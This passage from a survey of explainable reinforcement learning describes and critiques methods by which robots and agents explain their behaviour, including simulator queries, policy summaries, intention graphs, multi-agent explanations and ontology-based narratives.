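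Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's account of the scenario and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. No people took part. In the table, the score without the simulator comes before the arrow and the score with AXIS comes after it.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
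|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The paper reports that correctness improved by at least 7.7% for every model, though the averages for DeepSeek-R1 show a gain of about 7%. Goal prediction improved by at least 23% for four models. These are relative gains, and with 22 questions they are small in absolute terms. GPT-4.1's rise from 59% to 73%, for example, is three more correct answers. Action prediction improved for two models and declined for three. The judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions with no explanation, but only 27% of actions when given Llama's explanations without the simulator.

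The comparison also favors AXIS because, for each question, the researchers reported the explanation from the round that the judge had scored highest, while the models without the simulator had one attempt. A user would receive the final answer, which may not be the best. Still, picking the best round probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because in the lane-change scenario GPT-4.1's explanations averaged 3.78 for correctness over all rounds, compared with 2.33 without the simulator.

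It's hard to know whether people would agree with the judge, Claude 3.5. It often gave explanations lower ratings for completeness and satisfaction because they left out exact times and distances, details most people wouldn't want. These ratings fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama when they used AXIS, even though their explanations became more correct. Gyevnár and colleagues recognise this bias and call for a study with human participants.

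AXIS did worst when the explanation lay outside ordinary driving. In two scenarios, another car behaves irrationally, for instance by stopping as if to give way and then driving into the junction. The language models mostly ignored this and never tried making a car behave irrationally in the simulator. In three others, a car reacts to a vehicle hidden behind a building or another car. The models' instructions mentioned that vehicles might be hidden, and a model could have tested for one with the add command, but the models either missed the possibility or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well choose better experiments.

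### When the simulator is wrong

AXIS assumes that the simulator reproduces both how the world changes and how every agent in it behaves, and a better language model won't correct a simulator that doesn't. This assumption was easy to meet in the test scenarios, which were simulated with cars that followed known algorithms. On a real road, the other drivers are people. If the simulator makes them more cautious than they are, a rollout may show them braking for a manoeuvre that would really have caused a crash, and the car will wrongly report that the manoeuvre would have been safe.

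Some answers depend on the simulator more than others. A system can check whether the delivery robot would still have taken the long corridor on a dry floor by running the robot's actual policy, so the simulator only has to supply the right sensor readings for one moment. To predict whether the robot would have slipped, the simulator has to model the wheels' grip accurately, and its errors can build up over a longer run.

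Engineers can check a simulator by replaying what happened without changing anything. If the simulator had water but no yellow signs, the simulated robot would drive into the wet corridor that the real one had avoided, and the engineers would know that something was missing. But if they drew a sign beside every puddle, because the building usually looks that way, the replay would match. Removing the puddle would then also remove the sign, so the simulated robot would take the short corridor, and the system would wrongly report that the water had made the real robot take the long one.

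## How can an agent say when it does something, what it intends and how it works with others?

A simulator can show what the delivery robot would do at one junction on one afternoon. But the question "When do you take the long corridor?" covers every situation the robot might meet. A list of all the situations in which it takes that corridor would be too long to read, so a system has to find what they have in common. Questions about the robot's aims or its role in a team also concern the whole policy.

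### Turning a log into a sentence

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a method that much later work has borrowed. They wanted robots to answer questions from their human co-workers, who may learn little from a robot's control code even if they can read it. The method uses a record of the robot's behaviour, so it works for robots that run on hand-written rules, a table of Q-values or a neural network.

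First, someone writes a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the robot's state. Questions and answers use only these predicates. Suppose the delivery robot has three: the short corridor is wet, the parcel is urgent, and the battery is low. For every recorded state, the system marks each predicate true or false and notes which corridor the robot took.

| Short corridor wet? | Parcel urgent? | Battery low? | Robot takes |
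|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Long corridor |
| Yes | No | No | Long corridor |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Short corridor |
| Yes | No | Yes | Short corridor |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Short corridor |

To answer "When do you take the long corridor?", the system collects the states in which the robot took it (the first two rows). These differ only in whether the parcel is urgent, so the system drops urgency and merges them into "wet and battery not low". The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for shortening logical formulas, repeats such mergers until it has a shortest formula that covers all the target states and none of the others. A template then turns the formula into the sentence "I take the long corridor when the short corridor is wet and my battery is not low."

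The same record can answer two other questions. If someone asks "Why didn't you take the long corridor?" when the floor is wet and the battery is low, the system compares this state with those in which the robot does take the long corridor, and finds that the difference is the low battery. If someone asks "What do you do when the short corridor is wet?", the system collects the states with a wet floor and reports the robot's actions in them.

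The sentence can be wrong where the record has gaps. If the robot never encountered a wet floor with a low battery, an algorithm that is free to fill in the missing rows will choose the shorter formula "wet", and a listener will expect a detour that the robot wouldn't make. The answer also depends on which predicates are available. This list has no predicate for the yellow sign, so a robot that responds to the sign would probably give the same answer about the wet floor.

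A long list of predicates can make the formula slow to shorten. In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to 3ⁿ/ln n for n predicates, which is about 25 for three predicates and more than a billion for 20. Even the shortest formula may then have many conditions, and the template turns them into a very long sentence.

### Reading the rules from a tree

PolicyExplainer, an interface by Mishra and colleagues, draws the conditions as a diagram instead. It fits a decision tree to the trained policy and uses that tree to answer all of the user's questions. For "why", it follows the current state's path through the tree and shows the range in which each feature on the path must fall. For "why not", it finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the rules for both states side by side. For "when", it finds the end points of the tree that lead to the action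 and shows the rules for the three that cover the most states.

A tree that memorises its examples is normally a bad one, but Mishra and colleagues allowed it because they had the policy's action for every state and didn't need to predict new ones. Each tree agreed with the policy in at least 99% of cases, which is reassuring for a taxi on a small grid. In their medical example, however, an agent chooses HIV drugs using six continuous measurements, and they reduced the possible patients to the 568 most important states, so the 99% figure doesn't cover a patient who falls between those states.

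In one example, a robot can carry two boxes but has learned to carry one at a time. A user sees it pass a box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The user then asks when it picks boxes up, and the diagram shows that it does this only when it is carrying nothing. The user can now predict what the robot will do, but still doesn't know why training produced such a wasteful habit.

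Mishra and colleagues compared their diagrams with text answers generated by Hayes and Shah's method. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of RL used both interfaces to study a simulated taxi. They saw nine answers in each, three for each kind of question, and told the experimenter when they thought they had understood. With the diagrams, this took between 40 and 59 seconds on average. Some students gave up on the text, so the times for the two interfaces aren't comparable. All ten preferred the diagrams, and the lowest rating of the diagrams for ease of understanding was higher than the highest rating of the text.

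Nobody tested whether the students had understood the taxi, though. The text also listed every condition for an action, while PolicyExplainer's "when" answers gave at most three rules. Four students praised the diagrams for being succinct, so a shorter text might have narrowed the gap. Three HIV and vaccine researchers also found PolicyExplainer easier to use than the text, and one suggested replacing its Q-values with confidence values.

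### From conditions to intentions

A rule gives the conditions for an action but not its purpose. If you ask a cook why there is a pot on the stove, you expect to hear what they are making, such as pasta. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people give such reasons in about three out of four explanations of deliberate behaviour. Their system attributes reasons of this kind to an agent by observing it, without access to its reward or policy.

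The system first builds a policy graph. Each node is a state described by predicates. Each arrow has an action and a probability, which is how often the agent took that action in the first state and ended up in the second. The questioner then proposes desires that the agent may have. A desire consists of a condition and an action that fulfils it, such as being at the recipient's door with the parcel and handing it over. The agent's intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability that it will do so:

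I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state)

The sum covers every path from s to a state that meets the condition, and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire. The system attributes the intention to the agent only if the probability reaches a commitment threshold, which the questioner sets.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the long corridor on 80% of its trips and the short one on 20%. It reaches the door on 95% of trips through the long corridor and 60% of trips through the short one, and it always hands the parcel over when it gets there. Its intention to deliver, measured at the junction, is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the system can answer three questions:

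| Question | Procedure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do you intend to do? | List the desires that reach the threshold | Deliver the parcel (0.88) |
| How will you do it? | Keep moving to the next state with the highest intention | Take the long corridor, go to the door, hand over the parcel |
| Why take the long corridor? | Compare the intention before and after the action | It raises the chance of delivery from 0.88 to 0.95 |

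The "how" procedure always assumes the best outcome, even when that depends on luck. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore add a second version, which samples many possible continuations and records which fail.

The "why" procedure also allows for gambles. Buying a lottery ticket usually leaves the buyer poorer, but the small chance of a large gain can still explain the purchase. If an action neither raises the intention on average nor makes sense as a gamble, the system classifies it as unintentional. When the robot takes the short corridor, the chance of delivery falls to 0.6, so the system would classify that choice as unintentional, even though most of those trips end in a delivery.

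Actions the agent always takes pose an odder problem. The intention at a state already averages over what the agent does there, so if the robot took the long corridor on every trip, its intention at the junction would be 0.95 and entering the corridor would not increase it. Something similar happens in an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two agents cook onion soup together. An agent holding a dish in front of a finished pot has an intention of 0.82 to serve soup. It picks up the soup, which it has to do before serving it, but the reason the system gives is a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in that intention.

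"Why not" questions are harder still, because the agent may never have taken the action in question in that state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think that policy graphs cannot answer counterfactual questions, which would require a causal model.

### When no intention fits

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs for agents in five Overcooked kitchens, each from 1,500 recorded games. They proposed three desires: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding one to a pot that already held some, and serving soup. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled it with 91% probability. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in serving soup had an intention only about 15% of the time and otherwise seemed idle.

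Sometimes no intention fitted an agent's behaviour. One agent, which had trained with an imitation of a human player, was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires. Its training had failed and it was acting at random, but the pair's score had hidden this because its partner did all the work. The graph revealed the failure without any access to the agent's network.

An agent can also do useful work that the questioner didn't think of. In a kitchen divided by a counter, one agent couldn't reach the pot or the serving area, so it never fulfilled any of the listed desires. It could pass onions and dishes across the counter, but nobody had included that in the list. In a recorded game from the same kitchen, an agent showed no intention for about 80 steps because its partner hadn't passed it a plate. Later the agent got stuck, alternately turning and interacting with an onion on the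 counter. The system can mark such stretches, but a person has to decide whether the agent is broken, is waiting or has a desire missing from the list.

The opposite mistake is to find an intention where there is none. Even an agent that chose every action at random received some, in rare states where almost any behaviour would soon fulfil a desire. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a stricter test, intended for deciding whether an agent caused harm on purpose. They compare the agent's probability of reaching an event with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve:

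ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the delivery robot knocks over a cleaner's bucket on 90% of its trips. If the bucket blocks the only route, the best and worst policies might knock it over on 92% and 88% of trips. The difference of 0.04, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the scope of agency, is too small to support any conclusion. If the robot could easily have gone round the bucket, and the lowest probability was 10%, the scope would be 0.82 and ρ would be 0.98, which is strong evidence that the robot was acting to reach the bucket. A policy graph would give an intention of 0.9 in both cases. The stricter test needs a model of the environment good enough to calculate the best and worst policies, while a policy graph needs only observations.

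### A readable graph or an accurate one

A graph with few predicates is easy to read but merges situations that the agent treats differently. Adding predicates separates those situations but also creates more nodes, so each node's probabilities are estimated from fewer observations.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured what was lost in the simpler graphs by having a surrogate agent play from them. At each step, the surrogate looked up the current node and chose an action using the probabilities recorded there. In the simplest kitchen, one original agent and its partner scored about 251 points. With a graph that described only the agent's own load, the pots and the way to nearby objects, the score fell by 61 points. When the graph also included what the partner was holding and where it stood, the score fell by only seven. In the kitchen divided by a counter, the score fell from 108 to zero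 with the simplest graph, and adding the partner's position restored it.

The intention scores hardly differed between the graphs in that divided kitchen. Someone who checked only how often the agent fulfilled its attributed intentions would have had little reason to reject a graph that couldn't play the game, so it would be safer to check how well the graph plays too.

Setting the commitment threshold involves a similar trade-off. With a high threshold, the agent usually does what the system has predicted, but many of its actions have no explanation. With a lower one, the system explains more actions, but more of its explanations are wrong.

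### Asking about a team

The record is much larger when several robots work together, because the state describes all of them. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapted Hayes and Shah's method to teams. In its main example, a drone and two ground robots search for a victim, fight a fire and clear an obstacle. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one ground robot.

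When applied directly, the original method gives a strange answer to "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The answer is that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that robot does not detect the obstacle. These conditions happen to separate the recorded rescues from the other states, but they don't mention that the drone needs help.

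Boggess and colleagues solve this with filters. The designers specify which robots, predicates and joint actions matter for each task, and the system ignores the rest. The answer then mentions that a ground robot must detect the victim too. For "what" questions, the system reports only the most likely relevant action, so "rescue the victim, move, or wait" becomes "most likely to rescue the victim". Without the filters, the program couldn't answer "when" or "why not" questions within an hour for the larger teams, but with them it took less than four seconds for 19 warehouse robots.

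In a study, 116 people each answered six questions using filtered explanations and six using unfiltered ones. Some had to predict, for example, whether a robot would rescue a victim on a new map. Participants averaged 5.2 out of 6 correct with the filters and 2.3 without. However, the most useful fact in the filtered explanations, that the robots have to cooperate, came from the designers, not the policy. If the designers were wrong about which robots a task needs, the explanation would probably be wrong too.

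The same participants also compared two summaries of the team's most likely plan, a small chart of who did which task in what order and an animation of the robots moving. They answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation, yet they rated the two about equally on everything except completeness. (Searching for clips of an agent's behaviour is another way to learn about its policy.)

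### Why not in that order?

People may also want to question a plan with several steps, for instance by asking why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle together first, with robot II putting out the fire on its own afterwards. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, translate this into a logical formula:

P>0 [ ◇ (obstacle by I and II ∧ ◇ fire by II) ]

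The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if there is some chance that robots I and II remove the obstacle and robot II later puts out the fire alone. The robots can do any other tasks before, between or after these.

The system searches a graph of the team's recorded behaviour for a path that fits the questioner's plan. If it finds one, the answer is yes, because the team sometimes follows that order. If it doesn't, the recording may have been too short, so the system runs the policy again. It starts from the states where the team has completed the most steps of the plan and, among those, chooses the ones it has sampled least. It then adds the new behaviour to the graph and searches again.

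The system explains what is wrong only if this second search fails. It finds the first step of the plan that the team never reaches, compares the states in which the team completes that task with all the others, and selects the set of conditions closest to what the questioner asked for. The answer might be that the fire needs two robots. The system then corrects that step and repeats the search to find any later mistakes in the plan.

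Generating these answers took seconds in tests with up to nine agents. In a user study, people answered more questions correctly with them than with explanations adapted from a method for single agents. When a search fails, Boggess and colleagues claim only a high probability that the team can't follow the plan, provided that the extra runs are numerous and long enough.

### Teams that decide separately

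Both of these methods assume that one policy controls every robot and can see everything. Real robots often have to act on what each can see nearby, with no shared clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to such teams, whose separate logs often don't show which of two robots finished its task first.

Suppose robot 1 unlocks a storeroom and then lifts a crate together with robot 2. Robot 2 then delivers the crate. Meanwhile, robot 3 sorts the mail. The system combines the logs in a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow from one task to another only if their order is known. The arrows run from unlocking to lifting to delivering. No arrow connects sorting the mail to another task, because it could have happened before or after any of them.

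The answers keep this uncertainty by using the words "must" and "may". For example, the answer to "When do robots 1 and 2 lift the crate?" is that robot 1 must have unlocked the storeroom and robot 3 may need to have sorted the mail. The answer to "What happens after they lift it?" is that robot 2 delivers it and robot 3 may sort the mail. For "why not" questions, the system looks for missing conditions and marks the uncertain ones in the same way.

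Both words can mislead a listener. "May" covers every task whose order can't be determined from the logs, including tasks unrelated to the crate, such as the mail. "Must" can describe a habit instead of a requirement, because a robot that always does one task before another produces the same log whether or not the first task is necessary. The designers can remove some of these errors by choosing which features the system considers.

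Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and joined the results. They then compared the length of the answers to "when" questions by counting the conditions in each.

| Test | Robots | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions when joining separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
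| Opening doors | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |

The new answers are always shorter, but the one for the warehouse is unusable. The robots there work so independently that the system can't establish any order with certainty, and it lists 153 things that may be necessary.

Summaries of the whole team have a similar difficulty. Each diagram describes one run, and Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative. In the search-and-rescue test, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others. In a study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly when they saw the three most frequent plans as a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, and 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each robot.

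Another 21 people predicted the behaviour of a team with four robots and four tasks. They answered two "when", two "why not" and two "what" questions with the "must" and "may" explanations, and the same number with the joined explanations. They did significantly better with the "must" and "may" explanations on all three kinds of question, and the average gains were two to three times their standard deviation. They also rated them higher on all seven scales, including trust, and took no longer to answer. Part of the gain was almost inevitable, because the joined explanations left out tasks whose order was uncertain and some questions were about which tasks could come next.

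## What does an ontology add to an agent's answers?

Hayes and Shah's robots describe their behaviour with predicates such as "the short corridor is wet". The program treats this predicate only as a label that is true or false of a state. Nothing connects it with slipping, other dangers or any reason to avoid water. An ontology supplies such connections. It is an explicit, machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, usually written in a logical language so that a program can draw conclusions from it.

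### From a sensor reading to a hazard

A very small ontology for the delivery robot might contain four statements:

- Every wet floor is a hazard.
- Every oily floor is a hazard.
- Hazards can cause falls.
- A fall delays a delivery.

Suppose the robot's state at the junction includes a reading of 0.83 for how strongly the short corridor's floor reflects light. The designers count any reading above 0.7 as water, so the program adds the fact that the corridor's floor is wet. It then uses the ontology to infer that the corridor contains a hazard, that the robot could fall there and that the parcel could then be late. A template turns this into "I avoided the short corridor because its floor is wet and I could fall."

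A visitor can understand this answer without knowing about reflectance. The ontology is also easy to extend. If the designers add a line that classifies loose cables as a hazard, the program can explain why cables matter without further changes.

MYCIN could not explain why young children should not take tetracycline, because nobody had recorded what the drug does to teeth. An ontology gives designers a place to record this kind of background knowledge. But the designers supply that knowledge, not the agent, just as designers supplied the arrows in Madumal and colleagues' causal graphs. The ontology's logic also works only after someone has converted a number such as 0.83 into a term such as "wet floor".

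### Three roles for ontologies

*On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes how an ontology can serve as a reference model, supply common sense and control detail.

A reference model gives the people and programs involved in an explanation a shared vocabulary. One example takes explanations themselves as its subject. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, in *Explanation Ontology*, divide what an explanation depends on into three overlapping groups, which would look roughly like this for the delivery robot:

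| Group | What it covers | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person, their situation and their question | A visitor waiting for a parcel asks why it is late |
| System | The recommendation, the method behind it, and the data and knowledge used | The choice of the long corridor, the trained policy and the log |
| Interface | The question, the purpose of the explanation and its form | A spoken sentence meant to reassure the visitor |

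The ontology also defines fifteen types of explanation by what each must contain. A case-based explanation, for instance, has to refer to earlier cases. Chari and colleagues intend the ontology for system designers, who can look up which types they could offer with the methods and data they have. It helps them plan an answer and trace where the answer came from, but doesn't find the robot's reasons.

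An ontology adds common-sense facts that a statistical model lacks. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe an algorithm that fits a surrogate decision tree to a program for approving loans. When the algorithm uses an ontology, it builds the tree from more general concepts, and people find such trees easier to understand.

A system controls the level of detail by replacing specific concepts with general ones, or the other way round. In another of their examples, a program that predicts heart attacks shows a doctor a probability of 89%, along with asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping" segment in the heart trace. For a lay user, the system changes 89% to "high risk" and replaces the two findings with "high blood pressure", because the example ontology defines high blood pressure as their combination. The second answer is easier to read, but neither finding is a measurement of blood pressure,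 so the system could tell a patient with normal blood pressure that it was high. The bad definition is also harder to notice because the simplified answer leaves out the two findings.

### What the agent perceived and what it wanted

An answer can go wrong because the agent misread the situation or because it pursued a poor aim. *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018) explains perception and aims separately. Perceptual explanations cover the parts of an agent that learn to recognise things. They include the agent's confidence, which the system estimates from its performance in similar past cases, and the foil, which is the alternative to the agent's actual output. Cognitive explanations give the goals, beliefs and simulated emotions behind an action. For example, an agent that advises someone to eat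 vegetables might explain that it wants them to be healthy and believes they eat too few.

For the delivery robot, "I am 90% sure the floor is wet" would be perceptual, and "I want to deliver the parcel without falling" would be cognitive. A staff member who can see that the floor is dry would know to correct the first. Ontologies provide the vocabulary for both, with general concepts such as confidence and emotion at the top and domain-specific ones below.

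Neerincx and colleagues report early user studies of the parts of their approach. People did not always prefer the confidence measure they understood best, because they understood the simple measure well enough to notice its weaknesses and assumed that more complicated ones had the properties they wanted. Adults preferred explanations that cited goals over ones that cited beliefs, more strongly than children did. The ontologies were still under construction, so these studies give little evidence of what an ontology contributes.

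The cognitive half also assumes an agent whose programmers gave it explicit beliefs and goals. The system can look these up in such an agent, but not in a table of Q-values.

### Why tea and not cola?

Robots that plan can also look up their plans. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is asked for a drink. The robot finds one plan for bringing tea and another for bringing cola. The tea plan has six tasks, a cost of 27 and a duration of 27 seconds, while the cola plan has eight tasks, a cost of 59 and a duration of 59 seconds.

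Their ontology represents these three qualities and relations such as "is cheaper plan than". Rules compare the numbers, with lower values counting as better, and store the results as new facts. A plan is better overall only if it is better on every quality. If the tea plan were cheaper but took longer, neither plan would be marked as better overall. Designers can replace this rule with one that weights the qualities differently.

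An algorithm called ACXON then writes the comparison. It starts by collecting facts at one of three levels of detail:

| Level | Facts added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct relations between the plans | Tea is cheaper than cola |
| 2 | What each plan is connected to, and how those things compare | Each plan has its own cost, and the cola's is worse |
| 3 | Facts about those things | The costs are 27 and 59 |

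The method removes facts that are the same for both plans, much as van der Waa and colleagues removed what two simulated futures shared. It then groups the remaining facts into sentences and joins contrasting ones with "while". The resulting text is accurate but reads badly, as in "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'".

An ontology-based explanation can also be very long. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared ACXON with an older algorithm that describes each plan separately, using 30 pairs of plans from three standard planning problems. At the highest level of detail, ACXON reduced the average number of facts from 306 to 91 and the time needed to speak them from 13 minutes to just over four. That is still too long for a spoken explanation of why a robot chose a plan. They suggest starting with the less detailed level 1 version, which takes about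 nine seconds, and adding detail on request.

If the robot chooses by the same rules, these narratives give its actual reasons for preferring tea, much as MYCIN's printed rules did for its conclusions. The narrative includes the cola plan's higher cost but omits the reason for it, which most people would want to know, that the cola is further away.

### A language model does the wording

A language model can make these narratives shorter and more natural. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot arm and a person inspecting 12 metal cases for computer drives. When the robot was unsure about a case, it left that case to the person. For each of the 18 runs, all with the same person, the researchers measured the duration, the number of inspections and how often the robot was unsure.

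The system also labels runs as typical or atypical. For each measure, it finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the runs, and a run is typical if all three of its measures fall inside their ranges. ACXON then writes a narrative for each of the 153 possible pairs of runs. gpt-oss:20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, rewrites each narrative with instructions to make it shorter and easier to read while keeping the meaning.

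| Level of detail | Words: ACXON | Words: rewritten | Reading ease: ACXON | Reading ease: rewritten | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At level 3, the average explanation took 55 seconds to speak, down from about 12 minutes. When a simulated user asked for a shorter version, the model cut the average level 3 explanation from 121 words to 61. One rewrite shortened a narrative from 4,876 words to 941 but made it much harder to read. Its reading ease score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences, fell from −18 to −147.

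The similarity scores can't establish that the rewriting preserved the meaning, although Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude from them that it did. The scores compare how often each word occurs in the two texts, leaving out very common words, and ignore word order. "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" would get a perfect score of 1. A better test would extract each claim from the rewritten text and look it up among the ontology's facts, which should be feasible because the facts are already in a structured list. The researchers also did not test the explanations on users, though they acknowledge that such a study would be more informative.

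The explanations also don't cover how the robot's image classifier, the part that learned from data, reaches its results. They include how often the robot was uncertain about a case, but not what made the classifier uncertain.

### An agent that acts on a graph of facts

The robots that compare tea with cola or inspect drive cases have explicit plans, which an agent trained by RL usually lacks. Confalonieri and Guizzardi cite a survey that found quite a few combinations of symbolic knowledge with other kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, but described the use of symbolic knowledge in RL as "almost overlooked". One exception is HEX-RL, an agent for text adventure games that Peng, Xing and colleagues present in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*. It uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts about particular things, such as "the egg is in the nest",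 whereas an ontology contains general concepts and rules.

After each move, a language model reads the game's description and answers questions such as "What am I carrying?" The answers become facts in the graph, which the system divides into four parts: the attributes of objects, the objects the player has, the objects in the room, and locations. The agent's network gives each fact an attention weight, which affects how much that fact contributes to the decision. To explain a move, the system puts the facts with the highest weights into templates, producing sentences such as "egg is interactable".

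This connects the vocabulary to the decision much more closely than a translation added afterwards, because the agent chooses its moves partly from the same facts. But the network also receives the game's text directly, so a move may depend on a phrase that never became a fact, and the explanation would leave that phrase out. A high attention weight also doesn't prove that a fact changed the decision.

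The facts didn't lower the agent's scores much. Across nine games, HEX-RL earned an average of 28.2% of the available points when it also received a reward for discovering new facts, compared with 30.8% for the best of the four agents that Peng and colleagues tested it against. Forty people judged pairs of explanations from three of the games. Most preferred HEX-RL's explanations to phrases picked from the game's text by attention, and found HEX-RL's easier to understand and more reassuring about the agent's choice. The participants were generally unfamiliar with the games, and their preferences don't show which explanation was true.

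A single fact cannot explain a move whose benefit comes much later. In the game Zork, the agent has to pick up a lamp long before it reaches a dark place, and it gets no points for doing so. HEX-RL searches hundreds of recorded games for steps that tend to occur together in a certain order. It keeps the steps to which a language model trained on human games assigns a high probability, then narrows them to those that share an object or place with the move or are important for the score. The resulting answers explain, for example, that the agent took the egg in order to open it. People rated these explanations significantly higher than the step-by-step ones for showing how moves served the goal, but not for readability or the other measures. The language model may make the explanations more natural by removing steps that only this agent would take, but those are the steps a person most needs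 to hear about.

Peng and colleagues found that most of the unsatisfactory step-by-step explanations arose because the graph does not record the relevant kind of fact or because the language model had extracted a fact wrongly.

### Describing a network controller in logic

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and translates its numbers into logical terms. The agents in the paper control mobile phone networks. One divides radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, and another repeatedly chooses which of seven users to serve.

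A term such as inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users has increased and is now in the top quarter of the values seen. The system counts how often the terms occur together and draws a graph of how the agent moves from one symbolic action to another. For the first agent, this graph has at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for an earlier method that used the raw numbers. The graphs showed, for example, that a version of the second agent served as many users as possible from one group 58% of the time, and usually repeated that choice.

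The system can also use the same terms to change an agent's actions. When the second agent chooses an action, the system looks for a similar earlier state in which a different action earned a higher reward, and substitutes that action. This raised the median total reward by about 12%. Operators can also write a rule, such as not serving user 6. The reward rose when the system followed this rule by choosing from past actions, but deleting user 6 from the agent's choices reduced it.

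These gains are good evidence that the symbols preserve useful information about the network, but not that the agent's decisions depend on the same distinctions, since the agent still receives only numbers. Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge that the translation loses some detail and that someone has to choose the terms for each application. They judged for themselves how clear the explanations were instead of testing them on network operators. *SYMBXRL* provides a vocabulary more than an ontology, as it has no general rules explaining, for example, why interference is bad. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies another symbolic technique to RL, one that learns logical rules from examples.

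### A valid inference from a wrong reading

A planner's tasks and costs already have names, so an ontology can describe them directly. A learned policy only produces the next action, so before an ontology can help, a system has to predict what the policy will do later, perhaps by simulating it. The system also has to map the policy's states to concepts, which is harder to get right.

For classifiers, Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a method that trains a small network for each concept to estimate, from the activity inside the main network, whether the concept is relevant. This can be inefficient because there is so much activity to search, and some layers contain no trace of some concepts. In other methods, people link labels or input features to the ontology by hand. Confalonieri and Guizzardi conclude that mapping requires human supervision and manual adjustment, and has no standard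 procedure.

Even an accurate mapping can produce many false answers. Suppose the delivery robot's mapping correctly classifies 95% of wet floors and 95% of dry ones, and the short corridor is wet on one trip in ten. Over 1,000 trips, the system will report a wet floor correctly 95 times and falsely 45 times, so about a third of these reports will be false.

The ontology doesn't correct these errors. If a newly polished floor gives a reading of 0.83, the program still concludes that the corridor is wet, that it is therefore a hazard and that the robot could fall. The answer is false even though every inference is valid. Checking the ontology for contradictions won't reveal the mistake, because a wet corridor is consistent with everything in the ontology.

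Even when the mapping correctly identifies a wet floor, the explanation can give the wrong reason, for instance if the robot was responding to the yellow sign. The ontology's rules may also not fit the robot. If its wheels grip well on water, the robot may never have slipped in training and so learned nothing about falls, but the program will still mention falls whenever it detects a wet floor.

A language model can make all these errors harder to notice, because a short, fluent answer may leave out the 0.83 and the threshold of 0.7, which ACXON's clumsy level 3 narratives include. An engineer who finds that the floor is dry and shiny would need both numbers to see what went wrong, so the system should record them and show them when someone asks how it knows that the floor is wet.

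## How does a person put the question and receive the answer?

An engineer may want to ask how a robot knows that a shiny floor is wet. Designers can offer a menu of questions, a form for describing behaviour or a box that accepts any text. A less restrictive interface accepts more questions, but the system has to interpret more of what the person enters, so it is more likely to answer a question they didn't ask.

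### Picking from a menu

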